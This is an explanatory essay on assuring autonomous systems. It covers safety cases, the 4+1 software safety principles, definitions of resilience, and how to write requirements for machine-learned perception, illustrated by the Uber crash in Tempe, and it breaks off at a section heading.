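# Resilience and requirements analysis in the assurance of autonomous systems

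## What assurance is and what it leaves out for autonomous systems

Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system will behave acceptably. Engineers practise it in fields where a malfunction can kill, such as aviation, rail, nuclear power and medicine. They do it before the system goes into service, for a regulator or assessor who did not build the system and has no reason to take the builders' word for it.

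An autonomous system can operate without human control. Some are decades old and have good safety records. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, cite London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Driverless cars, and robots that share a factory floor with workers, are harder to assure. Their surroundings are complex, keep changing and are only partly visible to the sensors, and nobody has written down their goals in full. A person driving from York to London works out the details on the way, but an autonomous car has to make those decisions without a human driver's understanding of the world.

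Established assurance suits railways better than cars because it assumes that engineers can state the required behaviour in advance and that the system stays the same after they assess it. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and elsewhere are looking for an alternative to one-off certification because it is poorly suited to systems that learn and receive updates.

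### From hazards to tests

Assurance starts from the harm a system could cause. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For a small driverless van delivering parcels in a town, rolling onto a pedestrian crossing without having checked all of it is a hazard. No harm results if the crossing is empty, as it might be at four in the morning, but at noon somebody may get hurt.

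After identifying the hazards, engineers write safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what the system must do or avoid to prevent or control each hazard. "The van must stop before any crossing whose full width its sensors cannot see" is a safety requirement because a test could show that the van had broken it, whereas "The van must be safe" is too vague to test. In requirements-based testing, engineers then devise tests for each requirement, fix the expected results beforehand, and record which requirement each test checks. This method is good at exposing a system that departs from its requirements, but it does not help with requirements that nobody thought to write.

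Testing is also limited by time. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a critical system. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, mention a target of one hazardous event per ten million hours of automated driving, which the European Union and others have suggested. If such events arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below one per ten million hours, a developer needs about thirty million hours without an event. A thousand vehicles running day and night would take nearly three and a half years to accumulate those hours. The calculation also assumes that neither the software nor the traffic changes in the meantime.

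Engineers therefore reason about causes as well as counting outcomes, and they distinguish three terms that are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. A *fault* is the cause of an error, such as a cracked joint in the van's distance sensor or a wrong line of code. An *error* is the incorrect internal state that results when the fault becomes active. For example, the computer may hold a distance of forty metres when the true distance is twelve. A *failure* is incorrect behaviour that can be observed from outside the system, such as the van braking too late. Engineers can intervene at each stage by removing the fault before delivery, catching the error by comparing two sensors, or preventing the failure from doing damage.

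Machine learning, in which developers train a component on examples instead of programming its rules, fits the fault–error–failure model poorly. Suppose the van's camera software mistakes a person in a rain cape for a litter bin, although no part has broken and no line of code is wrong. The cause lies somewhere in the training data, the training procedure or the requirement, and it may be impossible to say which. McDermid and colleagues list the model among the things that need reconsidering for autonomy and machine learning, but propose no replacement.

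### The assurance case

Tests, analyses and reviews of a system fill thousands of pages, and an assurance case is the usual way to show what they establish. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about the system is true. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), use a widespread form of assurance case with three elements. Claims are assertions about a property of the system. Evidence is the factual material that supports them. Arguments are the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The top claim is usually too vague to support directly with evidence, so the engineer breaks it down using a small set of standard steps that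 researchers found by studying real safety cases.

For the delivery van, *concretion* first turns "the van is adequately safe" into a definite claim, such as a maximum rate of serious collisions on named streets. *Decomposition* then splits the claim by hazard into crossings, junctions and loading at the kerb. *Substitution* replaces a claim about the production van with one about an equivalent prototype. *Calculation* yields a stopping distance from speed and braking force, and *evidence incorporation* completes that branch of the argument with measurements from a test track. Every move needs a side claim to justify it. Splitting by hazard proves nothing unless the list of hazards is complete, and the prototype's results are worthless if the production brakes differ. These side claims are often routine for a conventional machine, but much of the argument for an autonomous one depends on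 them. Bloomfield and colleagues judged in 2020 that a full case for an autonomous vehicle was still an open problem, partly because some of the evidence it would need did not yet exist.

### The 4+1 principles

Standards for safety-critical software differ between industries in their terms and demands. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly summarize what the standards for aircraft, railways, cars and other systems have in common as four principles and a further one that cuts across them, hence "4+1".

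Principle 1 is that software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to the hazards of the whole system. The requirements have to name specific failures. For example, some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, had a fault called "key bounce", in which the software read one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could set the pump to 100. A general requirement for correct software would not have led anyone to look for this fault.

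Principle 2 is that the intent of those requirements must survive as engineers break them down into detail. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw. Its software was meant to prevent the use of spoilers and reverse thrust until the aircraft was on the ground, which was a sound high-level requirement. But the software treated the aircraft as on the ground only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or, for the spoilers only, if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew had banked the aircraft for a crosswind that did not come, so the weight fell on one side, and the wheel that touched the runway slid on the water without spinning up. Neither condition held, so the software blocked both the spoilers and reverse thrust, exactly as its specification required. The pilots could not override it, and two of the seventy people on board died.

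Principle 3, that the software must satisfy its requirements, can be harder to meet than it sounds. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software shut down the descent engines too early. Investigators found that the test team had not stressed the software enough with brief, misleading signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4 is that engineers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including side effects of design decisions that no requirement mentions. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But a restart erased the record of that failure, and when the backup failed too, the software went back to the broken accelerometer.

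The "+1" is that confidence in all this should match the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the two fail independently, the engineers could accept somewhat less evidence for the software.

These accidents are illustrations and do not prove that a system meeting all five principles is safe. Still, the principles are a fair summary of what a competent assessor looks for, and they are useful for examining the assurance of autonomous systems. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, attribute the difficulty to uncertainty in the assurance arguments for such systems. They expect a combination of extensions to conventional practice to go "some way" towards narrowing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.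 Related work shows where each principle becomes harder to satisfy.

| Principle | Where autonomy strains it |
|---|---|
| 1. Requirements address the hazards | In complex surroundings engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, so the list depends on which scenarios they thought of (McDermid and colleagues) |
| 2. Intent survives decomposition | A learned component gets its objective from examples, and what people intend is more varied than any specification, a mismatch known as the semantic gap (Burton and McDermid) |
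| 3. The software satisfies its requirements | Verification techniques for learned components were too immature in 2020 to support claims about behaviour (Bloomfield and colleagues) |
| 4. Engineers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour | Some behaviour emerges only from interactions between the parts and the surroundings, and knowledge of the parts does not predict it (Burton and McDermid) |
| +1. Confidence matches risk | Neither the standards nor York's own methods are precise about how much evidence is enough (McDermid and colleagues) |

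The strain on Principle 4 has the largest consequence. Burton and McDermid hold that some dangerous situations in complex automated systems will inevitably remain unknown when the system goes into service. If so, prevention alone cannot make the system safe, and it also needs some capacity to cope with events its designers missed.

### Three meanings of resilience

The usual name for that capacity is resilience, but authors in the field disagree about what the word covers.

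Bloomfield and colleagues in TIGARS distinguish two types of resilience using the *design-basis event*, a disturbance that the designers decided the system must withstand. Type 1 is resilience to such events, which engineers have long dealt with under names like fault tolerance and availability. Type 2 is resilience to anything beyond the design basis, whether a known threat that the designers dismissed as incredible or one that nobody had imagined. Bloomfield and colleagues think that engineers often achieve Type 1 but that Type 2 is much harder.

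Burton and McDermid make nearly the same distinction but use different terms. They call a system *robust* if it copes with foreseen events, and *resilient* only if it can absorb events that were unforeseen or unforeseeable. Much of what TIGARS calls Type 1 resilience would therefore not count as resilience under their definition.

Bloomfield and Rushby instead define resilience by the state the system is in. Their model has four states, which correspond to correct operation, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. Resilience is recovery from unsafe failure, whether or not anyone foresaw the event that caused it. A system that never fails unsafely therefore has no opportunity to show resilience, however unusual the events it encounters.

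These differences are easy to miss until two engineers apply them to the same incident. Suppose the delivery van depends on a mobile network to stay in contact with a control room, and three things happen to it in one week.

| What happens | TIGARS | Burton and McDermid | Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal drops in an underpass. The designers planned for this, and the van pulls in at a safe spot and waits. | Type 1 resilience | Robustness | Safe failure, so no resilience |
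| Messages start to arrive forty seconds late, which nobody foresaw. The van acts on none of them until its own sensors agree, and carries on safely. | Type 2 resilience | Resilience | No unsafe failure, so no resilience |
| The signal drops and the van stops across a tram line. The designers foresaw this too, and a standby crew moves the van before a tram comes. | Type 1 resilience | Robustness | Resilience |

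The authors do not unanimously agree that the van was resilient in any of the three incidents. A supplier could truthfully advertise the van as resilient under one definition, and a buyer who had another definition in mind would not get what they expected.

From here on, *robustness* means the ability to cope with disturbances that the designers foresaw. *Resilience* means the ability to keep or restore safe service under disruption, including disruption that nobody foresaw. All three incidents count as resilience, and the first and third also show robustness. Because resilience is defined so widely, "the van is resilient" means almost nothing unless we add to what and for how long. The definition also covers both foreseen and unforeseen disruption, which need different evidence. Engineers can test the response to an underpass by driving through one, but they cannot write a test for an event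 that nobody has thought of. For such events, they can at most examine general capacities that would help in many of them, such as noticing that something is wrong and being able to stop.

### Where the gap came to light

The two types come from TIGARS, a British–Japanese research project that ran from 2018 to 2020. It aimed to identify what was missing from the assurance of the first generation of autonomous road vehicles and which techniques might supply it. Adelard, a London consultancy, led the project with City University in London, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Japanese company WITZ as partners. According to Adelard's *TIGARS* page, the project was funded by the UK Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the University of York ran in partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation.

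In the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS (TIGARS)*, York describes a project that began with a joint workshop to look for assurance gaps in an experimental vehicle. The team then ran trials with that vehicle and with a "donkey car", a model car that hobbyists and researchers use to try out self-driving software. It published the results as eight topic notes, on subjects from simulation to security.

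Bloomfield and colleagues advised developers to plan the assurance argument together with the design. They wanted every assurance case to establish how much trust the system needs, whether it deserves that trust when it enters service, and whether it will continue to deserve it as threats and surroundings change. They also recommended an architecture that puts less trust in any single learned component. For resilience, they mainly advised deriving requirements from the whole mobility service before assigning them to vehicles, and they tried this on a parcel delivery service.

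The finding that resilience was a missing topic appears in an appendix. York was then compiling a Body of Knowledge, an online reference work on how to assure robots and autonomous systems, and the TIGARS team mapped each of its own notes onto the sections. The team found no matching section for its note on resilience and safety requirements, because the Body of Knowledge did not treat resilience as a distinct topic. The nearest material covered hazards, safety requirements and the effect of security on safety. This is modest evidence, because a missing heading does not show that the subject was missing from people's work, but it does mean that an engineer with a question about resilience had no obvious place to look in the reference.

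In July 2026, the index of the University of York's *Body of Knowledge* still had no heading for resilience. The outline of its structure dates from 2019. The closest entry is the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, whose objective is that the system should respond safely to changes while it runs. Practical guidance exists for monitoring, which is half of that task. The other half is deciding what the system should do when monitoring detects something. In 2024, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes* listed its practical guidance for this as "To be determined". The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *3.2.1 Managing failures of machine learned elements* used the same words. The 2026 index links to no practical guidance for either entry.

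York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which took over from the programme in January 2024, now promotes complete methods for building safety cases. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), revised in July 2026, describes the most relevant one. One of its eight stages deals entirely with operation outside the conditions the system was designed for. Engineers must show that the system recognises the boundary of those conditions, crosses it safely in both directions, and minimises risk while outside it. Much of this is resilience under another name, so the gap that TIGARS found is smaller than the index of the Body of Knowledge suggests.

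The top claim in the SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, yet the guidance covers only what engineers do before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues leave the management of safety after deployment to other processes. They also address only a single autonomous system, and set aside the extra problems that arise when several work together, as in a fleet of vans on one shared network.

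### Adaptation, learning and how much has to change

York's entry on change during operation gives the example of changes in behaviour "due to adaptation as a result of learning". This phrase combines two things that an assessor should separate. *Adaptation* is any change that a system makes to its own behaviour or structure while operating. A van that halves its speed when its camera reports heavy rain is adapting, but it follows a rule that engineers wrote and can test in advance. *Learning in operation* is the narrower case in which data encountered during use change a learned model or the system's memory. A van that uses last week's trips to revise its estimate of how people behave at a particular crossing is learning in operation, and an assessment made last month would not have covered that revision.

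Most machine learning models in vehicles do not learn in operation. The developer trains and installs the model, which then stays the same until the developer sends an update. An update also undermines the assurance case, but it happens at a known time, and somebody can check the new version before release. When a system learns in operation, there may be no known time at which to check the changed version before it is used.

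In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues on the TIGARS team (2019) argued that a disruptive technology needs a similarly disruptive approach to assurance, one that breaks with established practice.

Their phrase was "a corresponding disruptive assurance strategy". Five years later, McDermid and colleagues argued that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, though they need additions and, in places, revision. For instance, engineers must still look for single points of failure, whether or not one of them is a learned component.

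The two positions are more similar than they sound, and Philippa Ryan Conmy is an author of both papers. The disruptive strategy of 2019 was a framework of claims, arguments and evidence, which safety engineers had used since the 1990s. The York methods of 2024 also produce structured safety cases, with new stages for the parts that autonomy affects. The two positions differ mostly over how much new material the old structure will need.

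Experience so far gives the supplementing view some support. McDermid and colleagues report that engineers have applied York's method for machine-learned components to wildfire detection by satellite and to decision support in healthcare, and that a team not involved in developing it used it for a pedestrian emergency braking system. These cases show that engineers can build such arguments, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents. There was less experience with SACE, the method for the autonomous system as a whole. McDermid and colleagues themselves call the approach work in progress.

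## Stating what the system must do

Engineers normally refine a safety requirement in steps, from the whole system to its components and then to code. For example, the delivery van must stop before any crossing whose full width its sensors cannot see. To meet its part of this requirement, the brake controller might have to start braking when the distance to the crossing falls to the van's stopping distance plus two metres. The stopping distance is v²/2a at speed v and braking rate a, so a van travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared must start braking 14.5 metres before the crossing. A programmer can write this rule in a few lines of code. Every combination of speed and distance has one correct output, and a reviewer can check the code against the brake controller's requirement and that requirement against the van's.

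Aviation adds numerical limits to this chain, but only for hardware. As Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a safety assessment sets an upper limit on how often a dangerous failure may occur, and engineers divide that limit among the hardware parts. Software gets an assurance level instead of a failure probability, because the guidelines treat software faults as development errors to find and correct. The assurance level determines how rigorous the software's development must be.

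The van must also detect whether anyone is on the crossing, and it uses a learned component to do this. Developers train this component on labelled images instead of writing rules. They can refine the requirement as far as "report every pedestrian on the crossing" but no further, because nobody can write the more detailed statement that a programmer would implement and a reviewer would check.

### Why "detect pedestrians" is not a complete rule

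A complete rule would give the right answer for every image the camera could produce. For colour images of 1280 by 960 pixels, the number of possible images has almost nine million digits, so the rule could not list the answers and would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) calls "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. Somebody pushing a bicycle is presumably a pedestrian, but it is less clear whether a child on a scooter is one.

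Pai describes the problem mathematically. The learned model is a function f from possible inputs to outputs, and a true function g gives the right output for each input. The model is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every input x. A full specification would be g, which is usually unknown. Engineers can only ask how often the two functions differ:

Probability of failure = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all inputs. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. Since Pr(x) depends on the surroundings, the same model can have a higher failure probability in a town where more people carry umbrellas.

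To estimate this sum, engineers need the right answer for each test image, which they get from people who label the images by hand. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels were only 81 per cent consistent with their first. People may well label pedestrians more consistently than web pages, but the image labels are still the closest thing to a specification that the model receives, and they contain the labellers' inconsistencies.

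A *specification insufficiency* is a gap or mistake in a specification that can make a system hazardous even when the system meets the specification. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, covers such defects. The Airbus at Warsaw had one in a rule about weight and wheel speed that can be stated in a single sentence. Engineers have to assume that the specification for a learned component has many.

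### A missing requirement at Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected her first, and the lidar, a laser scanner, made the later detections.

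| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
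| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its software predicted an object's path from its recent movements and from a goal typical of its class, so it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane. The predictions went wrong because the software was designed to discard an object's earlier movements whenever its class changed, and to assign no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted that the woman would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian and observed her speed, but it never classified her as one. By the time it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than its design allowed.

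Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for these encounters. Yet nobody had turned this knowledge into a software requirement. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object.

The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, rather than the software's design. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The missing requirement mattered as much as it did because the human safeguard also failed.

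### The semantic gap and its three causes

Presumably everybody at Uber wanted the car to avoid people who cross in the middle of a block, but the specification did not include this. The difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires is called the *semantic gap*. Burton and McDermid attribute it to three causes, all recognisable at Tempe.

One cause is the complex and unpredictable surroundings. People on a street can do more things than anyone can list, although most people would quickly think of crossing away from a crosswalk.

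The system is also complex and unpredictable, as are its interactions with people and other machines. The software lost most of what its sensors had recorded about the woman over four seconds because it discarded an object's past movements after a change of class, and its classifier sometimes switched between classes. Each behaviour may have looked acceptable on its own. Discarding old movements, for instance, may have seemed reasonable because a bicycle moves differently from a car.

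The last cause is the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A driver who sees something moving into the road slows down without being told to, and without first working out whether it is a bicycle or a car. For software, somebody has to write this behaviour down or provide examples of it.

Even a careful writer may face conflicting intentions. Burton and McDermid include competing objectives and different parties' views of tolerable risk in what they call *specification uncertainty*. For example, a van that stops at every crossing, even when no one is there, satisfies a requirement to stop for pedestrians, but the drivers behind it may consider the unnecessary stops unsafe.

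### One requirement, from risk to data

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) refines a driving rule into requirements on training data. Its example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in the UK in daylight. The paper does not start from an accepted level of risk, so the first row below adds the target that Burton and McDermid mention of one hazardous event per ten million hours.

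| Level | Requirement | Assumed, not derived |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk | At most one hazardous event in ten million hours | That this risk is acceptable, and how much of it crossings may account for |
| Driving rule | The car stops at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing | People cross only at the crossing |
| Perception | At 50 metres, the software identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing, misses each in at most one frame in five, and places them within 50 centimetres of their true position | The car's top speed and braking rate, the one-metre limit for "close", the one in five and the 50 centimetres |
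| Data | Images show crossings and pedestrians of kinds found in the UK, with a sufficient range of weather, distances and partly hidden people. Labels enclose the whole person in a box that is at most 10 per cent too large | What range is "sufficient", and the 10 per cent |

The developer cannot calculate the second row from the first. Suppose the car meets ten occupied crossings an hour and crossings may use up the entire risk allowance. If every failure to stop counts as a hazardous event, the car may fail to stop at one occupied crossing in a hundred million. The developer still cannot work out from this limit how many frames the camera software may miss.

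The assumption in the second row excludes the situation that Uber's design had not considered, a person stepping into the road away from a crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and make it to keep the example concrete. But every requirement below it rests on that assumption, so a team could meet all of them with software that has never encountered this situation.

The 50 metres are meant to be the distance a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour needs to stop comfortably on a damp road, if it slows by 20 kilometres per hour every second. At that rate, however, the car stops in three seconds and about 25 metres. The other 25 metres may be a margin for making the decision, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not explain them. They tolerate missed frames because the camera takes 30 images a second and the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame. This supports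 allowing isolated misses, but it is not a reason to choose one in five over one in ten.

Some of the steps are real derivations. If a labeller's box left out a person's arm, a model could pass the 50-centimetre test against the box and fail it against the person, so the box must enclose the whole person. An enormous box would satisfy that requirement but mark empty road as occupied, so the box's size must also have an upper limit. Camera lenses get scratched with use, so the data must include images that show the effects.

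Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against the data requirements. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and lacked the British pelican crossing, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic. There was no fog, and nobody was running, carrying an umbrella or wearing a waterproof jacket. The videos also lacked people with disabilities and variety in skin colour. Most pedestrians were much closer to the car than 50 metres. A detector trained on JAAD had a miss rate of 29 per cent, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, and 47 per cent for the smallest pedestrians in the images, who tend to be the farthest away. A test on more images from JAAD could have revealed those miss rates, but not how the detector handles umbrellas or fog, because the test images would have lacked them.

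### Starting from a number

Two studies from 2025 try to derive requirements for a learned model from a permitted failure rate. Pai considers a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Because the warning only backs up the pilots' eyes, its loss counts as a minor failure, which is permitted once in a thousand flight hours. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to set the limit for signs missed by the learned detector at 4 in 10,000 flights. Assuming that an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 signs. The software examines twelve images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. Pai derives the number of detections required and the permitted probability of a miss in a single image.

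That last figure depends heavily on how misses cluster. Suppose the system confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six of twelve images. If misses are independent, the detector can miss 12 per cent of images while the system misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000. If the detector instead misses a sign in either all twelve images or none, it can miss only 0.02 per cent of images to stay within the same limit. Independence is doubtful, because a model that no longer learns always produces the same output for the same image, and successive images of one sign look much alike.

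Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, start from a limit of one failure in a hundred million hours for a function that keeps a car in its lane on a US highway. From this they calculate that the learned component that finds lane markings may be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. However, they set the required accuracy at only 0.889, which allows errors in 11 per cent of frames. They justify the lower figure by safeguards elsewhere in the car and by results from offline validation. Yet they derive two other requirements from the stricter 2.7 per cent limit, for *recall* (the share of real markings that the model finds) and *precision* (the share of reported markings that are real).

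The lower figure may be defensible, but it is a judgement made at the step that should connect the model to the accepted risk. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivation and the requirements on data to later work.

### Deciding what the system is for

A risk can only be judged acceptable for a known use. Bloomfield and colleagues (2019) found an assurance gap in how companies develop autonomous vehicles. A vehicle starts as a platform for trying out technology and gradually becomes a product. Until someone says how people will use it, nobody can assess its risks or how much they need to trust it. A few shuttles on a private site and a fleet that a city depends on may run the same software, but the fleet needs stricter requirements, and the early trials should already reflect them.

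A more agile developer could identify the requirements along the way. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the resulting system might not scale or, in the extreme, might be impossible to deploy. If the requirements are largely undefined at the start, they advise developers to assess first whether filling them in later is feasible. The car at Tempe was also still in development. How far Uber could trust its software depended on an attentive operator, so keeping the operator attentive should have been a requirement too.

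### What AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describes York's method for assuring learned components. The method has six stages and runs alongside development. Engineers first define the component's role in the system, then write its safety requirements, and then assure the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. The requirements must cover both performance and *robustness*, which here means maintaining that performance across the expected conditions. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and these four properties also organise the data requirements in the crossing example. Each stage also supplies part of the argument for a safety case.

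McDermid and colleagues describe two further analyses that connect the system's requirements to those of its learned parts. One looks for errors in the system's picture of its surroundings that could lead to a hazardous decision, and the other for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. At Tempe, the first might have caught the switching classifications, and the second the rule that delayed braking for one second after the software detected an emergency.

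ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on the car industry's existing safety standards. Under this specification, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, then refine them for that system's parts. Data sets have their own life cycle of requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers also have to choose and justify the numerical targets.

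Engineers who follow York's guidance still have to work out much of the detail themselves. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, neither AMLAS nor SACE, York's method for whole systems, gives detailed guidance on how to structure a requirement for a learned component, how to judge it, or how to show that it follows from the level above. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system in a simulator, also reports that the guidance was high-level and that the team had to work out the details for its own case.

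### Newer ways to narrow the gap

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a fixed sentence template for requirements on learned components. The engineer must fill in a condition, a measure and a threshold, as well as the number of inputs over which the requirement applies, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence required. Having to state the number of inputs makes the engineer less likely to overlook the difference between missing one frame and missing a hundred in a row.

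They also arrange the operational design domain (ODD) as a tree with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The ODD is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to work. Engineers tag each item by whether it can vary and whether it affects the learned component. They write requirements for a small part of the tree first, such as a sunny motorway, then add rain, and continue until the parts together cover everything relevant. The tags help limit the work, since ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 combinations. Engineers can also use the tags to check that the requirements cover every listed condition, but not to find conditions missing from the tree. For example, the operating restrictions that the NTSB describes for Uber's tests covered speed, road type, weather and road surface, but not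 where people might cross.

A list of conditions does not show how one affects another, and *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that assurance needs this causal information. A *world model* is a system's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what will happen next. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an assessor needs to know how a drop in visibility would affect this particular vehicle. The vehicle's risk can differ from the pattern in the recorded data, for example because the drivers in the data slowed down in fog and the vehicle does not.

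*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes closing the semantic gap with models that combine cause-and-effect links, probabilities and explicit constraints in a form that a machine can check. An engineer could trace how fog shortens the detection range, which leaves the vehicle less time to react, and derive a speed limit from that. The paper illustrates the approach with hazard analysis and requirements for driving. The models make assumptions easier to inspect but do not guarantee that the assumptions are complete. A causal model can omit people who cross mid-block, just as a written specification can.

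Another approach uses human performance as the standard, so engineers can measure a component's performance without defining the concept. Shahbeigi and Hawkins mention work that sets requirements for robustness to geometric changes in an image, such as rotation, by comparison with human perception. If people still recognise a pedestrian in an image tilted by ten degrees, the component should too. The standard is less useful where people see badly, such as at night.

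Hazard analysis can also supply requirements. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a method that derives requirements from unsafe control actions and links those requirements to properties of the learned component, such as its performance.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside driving, a spacecraft arm that grasps debris. Its 20 requirements include choosing a grasping point, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. Engineers wrote them in a restricted form of English with a precise meaning, so that software could check them during operation. The checks detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. In tests on a physical rig, hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

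### The case against specifying

A developer might object that machine learning succeeds at perception because nobody has to specify anything. If people could define a pedestrian, they would have programmed the definition. On this view, time spent writing requirements with guessed thresholds would be better spent collecting data.

This is right about the inside of the component. But the perception requirements in the crossing example state from how far away, how reliably and how precisely the software must find a pedestrian for the car to stop in time, without defining what a pedestrian is. Those figures depend on the brakes, the road and the other components, so a developer cannot learn them from a collection of labelled images. Training without a written specification also still involves the choices that a specification would contain. For example, a developer who trained a British car on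 JAAD alone would in effect have decided to leave out umbrellas and pelican crossings, probably without noticing.

A specification can also be useful without being complete. Salay and Czarnecki, whose proposal Shahbeigi and Hawkins discuss, recommend *partial specifications*, which state some properties and leave the rest to learning. An example would be a rule that an object keeps its recorded movements when its class changes. A tester can check this rule without a definition of a pedestrian, and it describes the change that Uber made after the crash. If people can write all the rules for a decision, the system may not need learning to make it. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype assistant for hospital emergency triage. Its developers used rules specified by clinicians so that others could examine its reasoning, and left the final judgement to a clinician.

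The objection is harder to answer for end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving commands. Such a system has no separate pedestrian detector for which engineers could specify a detection distance or miss rate. They can still write driving rules and data requirements, but not the perception requirements that connected the two. Burton and McDermid excluded end-to-end learning from their proposals in 2023 because it raised issues that needed significantly more research.

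## Finding hazards when no component has failed

Engineers write safety requirements to control hazards, so a hazard that nobody has found gets no requirement. Most established methods of finding hazards start from the possibility that something breaks, but nothing had broken at Tempe. Nothing is broken, either, when an automatic emergency brake stops a car on a motorway because its software has mistaken a road sign for another vehicle.

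An automatic emergency brake monitors the road ahead, typically with a radar and a camera, and stops the car if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted in time. Engineers have analysed it with several methods, and it is simple enough to show how the methods differ.

### Methods that start from a failure

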